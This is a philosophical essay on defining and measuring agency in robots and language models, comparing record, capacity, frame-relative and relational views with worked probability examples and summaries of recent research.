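A mechanic can wipe a delivery robot's software, but he can't undo the deliveries it has already made. On the record view, those deliveries settle how much agency the robot has. If observers have given n episodes of its behaviour the scores x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, each between 0 and 1, its record at time t is

R(t) = max(0, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

The leading 0 is for systems that nobody has observed yet. The view has no obvious defender, so the case for it has to be a reconstruction.

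### Why one success might be enough

A high jumper who has cleared two metres once and failed at that height twenty times has a personal best of two metres. Clearing the bar shows that she could, whereas she might have failed because she was tired or mistimed her run. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, make a similar point about poker. The best player at the table can lose because of bad cards, so losing doesn't show that she lacked the ability to win. If agency is like this, one good episode counts for more than any number of poor ones.

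The record view also seems to need fewer assumptions than the capacity view, which depends on what a system would do in situations that may never arise. A delivery robot rigged to erase its software at the next order is a puzzle for anyone who defines powers by what a system would do, but not for the record view, because the robot has already made deliveries. The record view also avoids the Megarian conclusion that the robot stops being an agent when it stops work each evening.

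However, a success shows only that the system had the ability at the time. A man who ran a marathon at 25 could run one then, but to conclude that he still can at 70, we would have to assume that he has kept the ability, and R cannot reflect its loss.

The success also has to be the agent's own. A beginner can win at poker with a lucky hand, and athletics officials don't recognise a 100-metre record if the tailwind was stronger than two metres per second. Similarly, an observer scoring a robot has to exclude episodes in which something other than the robot produced the result. To do that, she has to ask what would have happened if the circumstances had been different, which is the kind of question the record view was supposed to avoid.

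### What more watching does to the record

Suppose the delivery robot has a 2% chance, on each trip, of noticing a blocked road early and planning a way round it. The chance that somebody watches 50 trips without ever seeing this is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

More than a third of such observers would omit the best thing the robot can do from its record. An observer would have to watch 149 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

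The record can also exceed the capacity. Suppose the robot's true level is always 0.5, but the observer's readings follow a normal distribution around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest of ten readings is 1.54 standard deviations above the true level, and the highest of 100 is 2.51 above it. The expected record is therefore about 0.65 after ten readings and 0.75 after 100, although the robot hasn't improved.

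Defining agency as the highest level observed so far makes it unfair to compare systems that have been observed for different lengths of time. If one robot has been measured 100 times and an identical robot ten times, the highest of the 110 readings is equally likely to be any of them, so the first robot has a 10 in 11 chance, about 91%, of having the higher record.

Other ways of combining the scores have different faults. The table compares four of them on both examples. In the last column, the robot scores 1 on the 2% of trips when it plans ahead and 0 on the rest. The 90th percentile is the score that only 10% of scores exceed.

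| Rule | True level 0.5, expected value after 10 readings | The same after 100 readings | Success on 2% of trips, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Latest score | 0.50 | 0.50 | Usually 0 |
| 90th percentile | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0 |

The 90th percentile overestimates a steady robot too, but it settles at about 0.63 instead of climbing indefinitely. It can also fall if the robot gets worse. But it ignores anything the robot does less than a tenth of the time, so it would miss the rare successes that were the reason for using the maximum.

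Whether to use the highest reading depends on why the readings vary. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which language models took noisy measurements of toy blocks. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash got readings of 8.90, 10.47 and 8.41 cm for the same block. The model averaged them to get 9.26 cm, close to the true height of 9.46 cm, while the highest reading was more than a centimetre too tall. The block's height was fixed, so the variation came from the measuring. A high jumper's results vary because of her jumping, since the officials know exactly how high the bar is. Agency scores probably vary for both reasons, and the maximum is appropriate only for the variation that comes from the system.

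An observer who suspects that a high score was a fluke can test the robot again. If its true level is 0.5, the next reading will probably be closer to 0.5 than to 0.75. That would be a good reason to distrust the earlier score, but the highest level observed would still be 0.75.

### How to score one episode

None of this explains where the scores come from. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives one possible method, which turns Dennett's idea of explaining a system by its goals into a calculation. The method compares two ways of predicting what a system does. A *device* model maps the system's inputs and past behaviour directly to its next output. An *agent* model specifies a goal and predicts that the system will usually choose one of the best actions for reaching it.

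The observer doesn't know which device or which goal to consider, so she uses many of each. She gives every device model a weight and takes the weighted average of the probabilities that these models assign to the observed behaviour. This average is the device mixture, M_d. She does the same with the agent models to get the agent mixture, M_g, and also averages over how often an agent might choose badly. If she starts by thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

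P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where the system could move up, down, left or right. The device models could react only to the system's last move and whatever was in front of it, which still allowed about 10¹⁴ devices that follow fixed rules. The agent models had only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

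The numbers in the next table are the negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| What the system did | Device models | Agent models | Better described as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | A device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | An agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | An agent |
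| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | A device |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | An agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | A device, with probability 0.92 |

For the magenta balloon, the difference is 6.85, so the path was about 940 (e^6.85) times more probable under the agent models than under the device models. The probability that the system was an agent is therefore about 0.999. The inefficient trip to the blue balloon was also evidence of an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and few simple reactions would have led there.

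The result for the system that switched balloons depends on which models the observer includes. The agent models in that row allowed for a change of goal. When they did not, their figure was 92.14, and the device models predicted the path better. So the same episode could score near 1 or near 0.

P(agent) is a probability, not a degree of agency. A system that scores 0.999 isn't necessarily more of an agent than one that scores 0.9, because the observer may just have had a longer or clearer look at it. If we used these numbers in the record formula, R would be the observer's highest confidence from any single episode so far.

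Bayes' rule also combines episodes differently. Suppose the same system ran in circles on Monday and went straight to the magenta balloon on Tuesday. Tuesday's evidence favours an agent by a factor of about 940, but Monday's favours a device by a factor of e^19.47, or about 286 million. If the two episodes are independent evidence, and the system was the same type of thing on both days, the total evidence favours a device by about 300,000 to 1. The record stays at 0.999 because it keeps only the highest level observed.

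A defender of the record view could deny that the system must be the same type of thing on both days. A dog may kick by reflex when someone scratches its belly and chase a ball on purpose ten minutes later, and the kick is no evidence that the chase wasn't purposeful. If the question is whether a system has ever acted, one clear case is enough. This is a good reply, but it makes the verdict depend entirely on assessing the best-scoring episode correctly.

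### The lucky cart's permanent score

The score of the runaway cart that happened to stop at a customer's door depends on the observer's device models. If these include a cart rolling down a slope and bouncing off kerbs, they may predict the path very well. Similarly, Orseau and colleagues note that Newtonian physics predicts a falling stone's curved path more easily than the assumption that the stone wants to reach the ground. However, if the observer's models include only simple reactions such as "turn left at a wall", the cart may look much like a courier.

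She should also consider how many destinations would have impressed her. On a street with forty doors, a cart that stops at random has a good chance of stopping near one of them. The agent mixture partly corrects for this by dividing its weight among all possible goals. If the grid had contained forty balloons instead of four, each would have started with a tenth of the weight it had, and odds of 940 to 1 would have fallen to roughly 94 to 1. This correction isn't large enough to rule out every coincidence.

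Suppose the cart scores 0.99 for its trip but never makes the trip again. An observer releases it from the same spot a hundred times, and each time it crashes into a different lamp post. Its record stays at 0.99, because each crash only adds a low score to the list.

R can fall only if somebody corrects the score of an earlier episode. If the observer learns about the slope and decides that she misjudged the first trip, she can lower its score. This lets the record view handle the cart case, but the correction depends on knowing how the cart moved, not just where it went.

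### When models do less than they can

The asymmetry between success and failure is easier to see in systems that people can test many times. Everitt and colleagues wanted to know how far language models use the capabilities they have. They define a model's goal-directedness on a task as

GD = (A − B) / (F − B),

where A is its average result, B is the average result of choosing at random, and F is the average result it would get by making full use of its capabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm, full use of its abilities would give 19 cm, and it actually averages 18 cm, its score is (18 − 15)/(19 − 15), or 0.75.

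To estimate F, the researchers first tested separately the skills the task requires. For the tower, they asked each model only to find the height of a block, which was between 5 and 10 cm. The model could take as many measurements as it liked, each with random noise that had a standard deviation of 10% of the height. The researchers then simulated somebody who made errors of the same size and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. They ran 10,000 simulations for each task and setting. In March and April 2025, they tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, running each task 30 times at each block count (three, four and five).

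Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when finding the heights was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell well short of what it could have done. Long conversations don't fully explain the drop, because Google's models generally did better when they went through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

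These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. But the experiment shows that typical performance can understate a capacity. Someone who had watched only the larger tasks would have thought the models worse at measuring than they were. A record that included the separate measuring tests would have been more accurate.

But the record would not have shown what the experiment was designed to measure. Two models with the same best run would have the same record, even if one always tried hard and the other usually gave up early. GD depends on the average result because goal-directedness, in this sense, is a model's tendency to use its abilities. The formula does use a maximum to calculate F, but it is a maximum over everything a model with those abilities could do, rather than over its observed behaviour. Empowerment is also a maximum over possible actions.

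In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give another example of how much a maximum can leave out. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of five sizes and six wall densities. They ran it ten times on each of ten grids of each type and recorded how often it chose each move. Its choices became less accurate and more variable as the grids became harder.

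In a separate test, the model could choose between two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% of runs without it. If each run has the same chance p of success and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

After ten runs, this is over 99.999% in both cases. If reaching the goal scores 1, the record would almost certainly be 1 with or without the key, so it wouldn't show that the key made any difference. Yet the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, which might matter to anyone trying to work out what the model was pursuing.

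### Five dimensions and no highest score

So far, each episode has had a single score, but Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* divides agency into five dimensions. A system is more *goal-directed* if it compares the value of different outcomes instead of acting from habit. It is more *autonomous* if it starts its own activity and learns from the world rather than relying on what its designer put in. *Efficacy* is its ability to affect the world without help, and *planning* is its ability to make decisions that depend on one another over a long period. *Intentionality* is its ability to act for reasons, which may require the ability to reflect on them.

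Dung allows us to say that system A has higher agency than system B if A is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. Otherwise, we can only compare them dimension by dimension. We can apply the same rule to two days in the robot's life, with invented scores out of 4:

| | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
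| Wednesday | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Monday is higher for planning and Wednesday for autonomy, so neither day is higher overall. The maximum is therefore undefined, and R has no value.

Adding up the scores gives Monday 12 and Wednesday 11. But if planning counts half as much as the other dimensions, Monday gets 10 and Wednesday 10.5. Someone has to decide how much each dimension counts before there can be a record, and watching the robot for longer won't help them decide.

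We could instead keep a separate record for each dimension, which would give the robot 3, 4, 3, 4 and 0. However, nobody has seen it reach all these levels at once. It may plan well only when somebody has told it exactly what to do, in which case the combined profile overstates its abilities.

Separate records also can't represent a loss. Dung discusses people with locked-in syndrome, who can't move except to communicate with their eyes. They are still agents and may score highly on the other four dimensions, but their efficacy is much lower than it was. A record of a patient's highest observed efficacy would stay at the level it had reached before she became ill.

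### When behaviour misleads

Even with a way of ranking episodes, an observer would know only what the system did, and very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Kagan and colleagues argue that if outward behaviour is the only test of agency, we risk confusing agents with good imitations of them. They propose a condition on how a system processes information. Class I systems have no memory and respond to their present input. Class II systems have a memory but transform their inputs by a fixed rule. Class III systems change that rule as a result of their own activity. On this account, agency requires Class III, but not every Class III system is an agent.

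A system belongs to the class of the highest-order processing it contains. This is also a maximum, but it depends on how the system works rather than on what anyone has observed, so a robot with adaptive software would belong to Class III before anyone had switched it on.

The two approaches can disagree about a system that plays well by fixed rules. Orseau and colleagues mention a neural network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. When used on its own, the network doesn't look ahead and only reacts to the current position. They think it may still be better to describe the network as wanting to win, because describing its mechanism would require a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers. If its rules stay fixed while it plays, the network would presumably fail the condition for Class III, however many games it won.

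In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong points out that people attribute agency too readily. In Heider and Simmel's 1944 experiment, for example, people saw moving geometric shapes as agents. Wong thinks we would withdraw an attribution of agency if we discovered that nothing inside the system plausibly supported it, even if the system had met strict behavioural criteria. Wong also observes that it can be harder to tell whether a stretch of behaviour is an action than whether the system is an agent. This is awkward for the record view, which has to score the individual stretches first.

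One reply is that the right behavioural test can reveal a mechanism. Dung cites outcome devaluation experiments, which psychologists use to distinguish goal-directed control from habit. An animal learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unappealing, for example by letting the animal eat its fill, and sees whether it still presses the lever. If it presses much less often, its behaviour seems to depend on how much it values the food. If it continues as before, it is probably acting from habit.

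This shows that behavioural evidence is better than the objection suggests, but no single lever press distinguishes the two animals. The evidence is the change between the two stages, so a defender of the record view would have to treat the whole experiment as one episode. The score would then measure how the animal responds when its situation changes, which is close to what the adaptation test measures.

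Researchers can sometimes also examine a system's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues trained a smaller network to reconstruct, from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity, a map of the grid the model was trying to cross. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, so more than half of the apparent failures may have been sensible moves based on a mistaken picture of the grid. The evidence is tentative, because the reconstruction labelled only about 70% of the squares correctly, and changing the activity in a single layer of the model didn't alter its moves. If this interpretation is right, it supports the idea that failures can hide an ability, and suggests that an observer may need more than the system's behaviour to identify which failures do.

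### The robot's stages

Suppose that the delivery robot's best score during its year of service is 0.9. If what it does while working counts as acting, and somebody has found a defensible way to score it, the record view gives these verdicts:

| Stage | Record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. Assembled, no software | 0 | Nobody has seen it do anything |
| B. Software installed, never switched on | 0 | Nobody has seen it do anything |
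| C. Delivering parcels | Rises to 0.9 during the year | Each new best score replaces the old one |
| D. Switched off overnight | Its best score so far | Low scores overnight make no difference |
| E. Wheels removed, controller intact | Its best score so far | Removing the wheels doesn't change what it has done |
| F. Software wiped after a year of service | 0.9 | Wiping the software doesn't change what it has done |

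The record view clearly disagrees with the capacity view at stages B and F. At B, the robot has everything it needs to deliver a parcel, and an identical robot from the same factory may have delivered hundreds, but those deliveries don't count because they belong to the other robot's record. A defender of the record view could assign the record to the whole product line instead, but then a robot built with a faulty controller would inherit it too.

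F is worse, because the robot can do no more than it could at A, yet it has a record of 0.9. A defender could rightly say that 0.9 is the amount of agency the robot has *shown*, but we can't tell from it whether the robot is an agent now. The record is more useful as evidence of a capacity. If the robot's best episode was a real success and nothing has since removed the ability, it can probably do the same again. At F, the owner knows that somebody has wiped the software, so last year's deliveries give him no reason to expect one tomorrow.

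## Whether agency belongs to the system alone or depends on its situation

The capacity, essence and record views all attribute agency to a system without considering where the system is, where it ends or who is judging it. Suppose the owner of the delivery robot switches it on in an unlit mine, where its only sensor, a camera, is useless. Its battery, wheels and software are the same as when it was delivering parcels in the street. If agency depends only on the robot itself, the robot should be as much an agent in the mine as it was in the street, but perhaps agency also depends on the robot's situation.

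### A robot in the dark

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, would deny that the robot in the mine is an agent. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment and that senses and acts on it over time, pursuing its own agenda and affecting what it senses later. A robot with only visual sensors can't sense an environment without light, so it isn't an agent there. They conclude that systems are agents only with respect to some environment.

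That could mean the environment a system is in now, or any environment it could be in. A textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defines an agent as anything that "can be viewed" as perceiving and acting on its environment. Franklin and Graesser read this as requiring only that the thing be an agent in some environment. The robot in the mine passes that test because it would be an agent in the street above. It would fail a test that considered only its current environment. The two tests resemble tests for general and specific ability, so a capacity theorist can accept both.

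If receiving input is sensing and producing output is acting, however, the looser test makes every program an agent. Franklin and Graesser exclude a payroll program because its output doesn't normally affect what it senses later, and because it runs once and then lies idle until somebody calls it again. The idleness would also count against the delivery robot, at least overnight. Whether the payroll program's output affects its later input depends on the company. If staff who see a large overtime payment work more overtime the next month, it does, although nobody has changed the program's code.

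A commenter on an online forum treated this dependence as a matter of degree, defining a subsystem's agency as the extent to which good models of it predict its behaviour in terms of high-level effects on the world. By this definition, a chess program has high agency while playing a game whose outcome matters to us, and low agency otherwise. Giving someone an army would also increase her agency, and the commenter wasn't sure this was a desirable result.

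### The key and the changed lock

A capacity theorist may reply that darkness only masks the robot's capacity, and that the chess program is just as good at chess when nobody is playing. This reply assumes that a thing's powers depend only on what it is like in itself. Lewis thought this was true of all dispositions. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are *extrinsic*, meaning that a thing could have one while an exact duplicate lacked it. One of her examples, taken from Sydney Shoemaker, is a key's power to open a certain door. If somebody changes the lock, the key loses that power even though the key itself hasn't changed.

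The key may have sat unused in a drawer all week, yet it could open the door on Monday and couldn't on Friday. So a standing power can still depend on the thing's surroundings. On the capacity view, agency is a standing power, but that leaves open whether it is also intrinsic.

Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, denies that the key loses its power to open the door when the lock is replaced. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and likewise the key would still open the door if somebody put the old lock back. Park also argues that extrinsic dispositions explain nothing. The key opens the door because of its shape and solidity, which it has whatever lock is on the door.

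If the argument about putting the old lock back worked, nearly every key could open nearly every door, since even the neighbour's key would open this one if somebody fitted the neighbour's lock to it. It seems better to distinguish two powers. The key has an intrinsic power to open locks with a certain arrangement of pins, and it keeps this power when the locksmith changes the lock. Its power to open *this door* also depends on the door's lock. *Finkish Dispositions* makes a related point, which Lewis credits to Martin, that dispositions can come in pairs. The key is disposed to turn the lock, the lock is disposed to turn for the key, and together they produce the turning.

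Another of McKitrick's examples is more useful for thinking about agents. A city that bombers could destroy is vulnerable. McKitrick says it would stop being vulnerable if its government built a defence system outside the city that shot down every hostile aircraft, even though its buildings would be no stronger. Park insists it would still be vulnerable. But it sounds odd to call a perfectly defended city vulnerable, whereas Lewis's glass seems to remain fragile even when a sorcerer protects it. "Fragile" describes how a thing is made, while "vulnerable" at least partly describes its position.

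"Agent" mostly works like "fragile", which describes a thing whatever its situation. A woman in solitary confinement is still an agent, and most people would say the same if her cell were pitch-dark. But people also say that prison has taken away her agency, and this use of "agency" is more like "vulnerable", which depends on the situation. The forum commenter's definition and the empowerment measure both follow this second usage. The capacity view is about the first, so it is consistent with the robot in the mine losing most of its influence and still being an agent.

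If Franklin and Graesser are right that the robot stops being an agent in the mine, it can't be essentially an agent, because it loses its agency and continues to exist. An extrinsic property could still be essential, at least on Kripke's view that nobody could have had different parents, since having certain parents is a relation to other people. On the record view, the move to the mine changes nothing, because the robot's best score stays the same. However, a robot that had spent its whole life in the mine might have a record of 0, even if an exact duplicate had done well in the street.

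### Weights, a running model and a character

To ask about a system's surroundings, we have to know where the system ends. This is fairly easy for a robot in a metal shell, but not for a large language model, a program that extends a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Someone who calls a language model an agent could be talking about any of the following:

- The *weights* are the numbers that training produced, which somebody can store on a disk like any other file.
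- The *running model* is a computer that has loaded the weights, together with software tools that let its output change a user's calendar, for example, or edit a program.
- The *character* is the assistant, or other speaker, in whose voice the text is written.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds gave an early statement of the difference between a model and its character in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They describe a chatbot as playing a part, but it doesn't commit to one version of the part, whereas a human actor might. In a game of twenty questions, the chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers the player's questions. When the player gives up, it names an object that fits its answers. But if the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well, so the character may never have had an object in mind.

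On the capacity view, the weights are a poor candidate for the agent. Weights stored on a disk can do nothing until somebody connects the disk to a computer with a program that can run the model, which is more like installing the delivery robot's software than switching the robot on. The running model is a better candidate because it keeps whatever capacities it has while it waits for the next message, even though it computes nothing during that time. The character, meaning the assistant in the text, depends on the running model for its powers. If the character decides to move a meeting, it may succeed, but only because the running model has access to the calendar. Without that access, the character could still say it had moved the meeting, but the claim would be false.

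On the essence view, the character may be a better candidate for agency than the weights. The weights could equally well produce a weather report, whereas an assistant who arranges people's travel is by description someone who pursues goals. But Hamlet is also by description someone who acts, and we don't count him as an extra agent in the theatre. What is essential to a character may be true only in the story. Someone could answer that the assistant can book a flight and Hamlet can't. Still, if an actor booked a flight while playing Hamlet, the actor would be the one who booked it.

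The difficulty for the record view is deciding whose record an episode belongs to. Suppose one conversation in a million contains a superb piece of planning. If the record belongs to the weights, every copy of the model gets the credit, including copies that have never run. If it belongs to the running model, only the copy that did the planning does. If it belongs to the character, a company could replace the model behind its assistant but keep the assistant's name, and the new model would inherit the old model's record.

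Recent disagreements about AI agency may be partly about which system is supposed to be the agent. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium at which the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi denied that language models are agents. In her view, they reproduce patterns in linguistic data and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, discussing larger systems that use tools and up-to-date information, accepted that these interact with and adapt to their surroundings, but said that their goals still come from outside. Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than human beings, whose biology and upbringing also shape them. He preferred to ask which kind of agency a system has: minimal, intentional (with beliefs and desires) or rational (with the ability to revise them in response to reasons).

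An argument from linguistic anthropology also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle describe Paul Kockelman's view that language models have access to the words around a word but little or no access to the things that words are about. They note that he is discussing models without external software. If the system includes a web browser and a calendar, the model may still receive only text, but changes in the world can now change that text. This weakens Kockelman's objection but doesn't answer Hattiangadi's, because access to a calendar doesn't show that the model or the larger system has desires.

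### Agents in the eye of the predictor

Perhaps there is no fact about which of these is really the agent, only a choice about how to describe them. People who hold this view often appeal to Dennett, who distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. We take the *physical stance* when we work out the behaviour of its parts from the laws of nature. We take the *design stance* when we assume that it will work as its designers intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. We take the *intentional stance* when we ascribe beliefs and desires to it and predict that it will do what is rational given them. Few people could predict a chess program's next move from its circuits, but a good player can often predict it by asking which move would help the program win.

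jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, concludes that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent. Dennett's own position is less extreme. He thinks that the patterns we see from the intentional stance are real, even if we can see them only from that stance.

In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed that the intentional stance explains our concept of agency but asked why its predictions come true. If a system has behaved like an agent in every situation so far, we need some reason to expect the same in a new one. jbkjr replied that we can require the predictions to hold in new situations, but conceded that a model that meets this requirement should follow the causes of the system's behaviour as closely as possible. If we have to know how the system works before we can rely on the stance, the stance's success is evidence of something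 in the system, and the observer contributes less than it first seemed.

Another commenter went further and claimed that there is never an observer-independent fact about what something is. A critic answered that this confuses what we can know with what exists. Even if nobody could be certain that the sky is blue, it could still have a colour.

### Four conditions and four choices

Abel and colleagues argue in more detail that we can judge whether a system has agency only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of commitments that the system itself doesn't determine. They support this claim by considering their four conditions of agency in turn.

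To decide whether a system is an individual, we have to choose its boundary. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we may or may not count as part of her, depending on what she is doing with it. Similarly, if a program learns with a neural network, we could include the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. The choice matters mathematically because the best policy for the program can depend on it.

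The system must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its wings, but a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over doesn't seem to be the source of its fall. Causal models can make this difference precise, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether their method finds an agent depends on which variables the modeller includes.

Having a goal may be the hardest condition to pin down. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C can be described as wanting the room at 20°C, and a rock as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock. There is a mathematical version of this problem. In reinforcement learning, a policy's value is the total reward it can expect to earn, often with later rewards counting for less:

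V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

If a goal gives zero reward for everything, V is zero for every policy, so whatever a system does is optimal for that goal. To rule out such goals, we have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations.

The last condition is adaptation. Suppose a policy turns left at a red door and right at a blue one. We could call it adaptive, because its output depends on its input, or fixed, because it always responds to the same colour in the same way. Abel and colleagues conclude that we must first agree on which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

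Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a proof and a precise definition of frames to future work. The part about boundaries is also weaker than the rest, because choosing a boundary seems to be choosing what to talk about. A woman weighs less without her stick, but nobody infers from this that weight is relative to an observer's commitments. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and say that their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

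The other three parts show that reasonable frames can disagree about some systems, but not that they disagree about every system. Perhaps a woman planning a holiday counts as an agent in every frame that anyone has good reason to use, and a rock in none of them. The thermostat would then be a borderline case. To rule this out, Abel and colleagues would have to show that no frame is better than any other. They call the commitments arbitrary, but they also say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest that one might be the frame's power to predict or explain.

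### A counter with beliefs

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) propose that an agent is a pair consisting of a system and a POMDP that we can consistently interpret the system as solving, which makes the interpretation part of the agent. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which someone tries to earn rewards without being able to observe the state of the world directly.

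In an invented example, the delivery robot has reached a customer's door, and a small controller operates its parcel hatch. Each second, the controller detects either footsteps or silence. It keeps a count, n, which starts at 0, goes up by one for footsteps and goes down by one for silence. It opens the hatch whenever n is greater than 0.

To interpret the count as a belief, we need a model of what the controller can't observe. Suppose that the customer is either at home or out, and stays that way. The chance of hearing footsteps in any second is 0.8 if she is at home and 0.2 if she is out. We can then interpret the count as the belief

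P(home) = 4ⁿ / (4ⁿ + 1).

At n = 0 this is 0.5, and at n = 1 it is 0.8. The interpretation is consistent only if the belief changes as Bayes' rule requires. Starting from 0.5, hearing footsteps should raise it to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

which is what the formula gives. The same holds at every other count, because footsteps always multiply the odds by four and silence divides them by four.

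We also need a goal. Suppose the reward per second is 1 while the hatch is open and the customer is home, −1 while it is open and she is out, and 0 while it is shut. Opening the hatch is then worthwhile exactly when P(home) is above 0.5, which is when n is above 0. So the controller always does what is best according to the beliefs we have given it, and the controller and this problem together make up an agent.

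But another interpretation works just as well. Suppose footsteps are more likely when the customer is *out*, and the reward is for opening the hatch when nobody is there. A high count then means she is probably out, and the controller again does what is best. The same controller therefore belongs to two agents with opposite beliefs and goals. A problem with only one possible state of the world and no rewards seems to fit any controller, so the proposal probably needs a further rule to exclude trivial problems.

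Still, not every interpretation fits. If the controller opened the hatch only when n was negative, neither of these two would. We choose which problem to consider, but how the controller works determines whether it solves that problem. Biehl and Virgo ask whether an interpretation is consistent with a system's physical workings, and they contrast this with Dennett's test of whether it improves our predictions.

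Their proposal also conflicts with Franklin and Graesser's. Whether a consistent interpretation exists depends only on the machine, because beliefs can be consistent without being true. The controller would fit the same problem at the bottom of a mine, with no customer or door. Even a machine with no outputs could have "actions" within an interpretation. So an account can make agency relative to an interpretation without making it depend on the environment.

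The proposal requires exact reasoning, and this matters for real machines. A controller whose count stopped at 100 would not qualify under the interpretations above, because another footstep should strengthen its belief but would leave the count unchanged. Biehl and Virgo leave such approximate reasoning to other accounts, and don't claim that all agents are rational or have beliefs.

### Agency that other people grant

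Timaite and Castelle think it is a mistake to look for agency in a system, even relative to a frame. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency emerges from social interaction and can vary with the observer and the legal setting. They adopt Enfield and Kockelman's account, which divides agency into *flexibility* and *accountability*. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Accountability concerns how other people respond to someone, such as by praising or blaming her, recognising her right to do something, or holding her to a duty.

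Timaite and Castelle examine six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research, and only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any element of accountability. They ask whether people would praise or blame an AI system for what it did, or give it a present and expect something in return. They think that if these questions sound absurd, the system isn't yet an agent in the relational sense. A state can also grant agency within limits, as California did when it allowed self-driving cars onto its roads, and can take it away.

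Unlike the others, this account explains how two people can agree on everything a chatbot does and still disagree about whether to hold it responsible. That disagreement has practical consequences. Timaite and Castelle worry that companies will call their products agents so that the products get the blame when something goes wrong.

As a definition of agency, however, the account has trouble with people whom nobody recognises. A castaway who builds a shelter and catches fish on an uninhabited island is an agent, though nobody is there to praise, blame or license her. A society that refuses to treat some of its members as agents may do them a terrible wrong, partly because they are agents. Facal reports that at the 2026 symposium, Alexis Morin-Martel warned that people surrounded by convincing chatbots may start treating real human beings as if they weren't agents. He is describing a failure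 to recognise agency, which makes sense only if people have agency whether or not others recognise it.

The view that others grant agency also leads to a regress. Timaite and Castelle quote the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues, who say that not every entity can grant agency. If only agents can grant it, somebody must have been an agent before anyone granted her agency. A defender could reply that people came to recognise one another as agents gradually and together, as speakers of a language gave words their meanings. This may be true of accountability, but it is much less plausible for whatever lets a wolf stalk a deer.

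### Is a frame only a point of view?

Kagan and colleagues object in a footnote that if agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, it belongs to the perspective and not to the system. It could then not be an objective feature of anything.

This objection is too quick, because a property can depend on a frame without depending on anyone's opinion. A train may be moving at 100 km/h relative to the track and not at all relative to a seated passenger, and physicists have exact rules for converting between the two speeds. Similarly, it can be an objective fact that a thermostat meets the four conditions relative to a given frame. But Abel and colleagues haven't yet supplied rules for converting between their frames. Their frames also include standards for what counts as a meaningful goal, which seem to be matters of judgement rather than choices of coordinates, so the objection is stronger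 against that part of their view.

Kagan and colleagues may not have avoided frames themselves. They list classical on/off thermostats as Class I systems, which have no memory, and "bang-bang" thermostats as Class II, although both just switch the heating on and off. The two can differ in a real way. A thermostat that switches on below 19°C and off above 21°C needs some memory, because at 20°C its behaviour depends on what it was doing before. The line between Class II and Class III is harder to defend, because it raises the same problem as the delivery robot that corrects for swapped wires. If we count the changing part of a Class III system's rule as memory, the system follows one larger rule that never changes. To exclude that description, we would need a reason to treat some internal changes as changes of rule and others as changes of memory.

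If agency is relative to a frame, can it still be essential to anything? In its modal form, the essence view can adapt. "Seven is greater" is incomplete, but seven is necessarily greater than five. In the same way, let A(x, f) mean that x is an agent relative to frame f. The claim about a particular wolf, w, becomes

□(w exists → A(w, f)).

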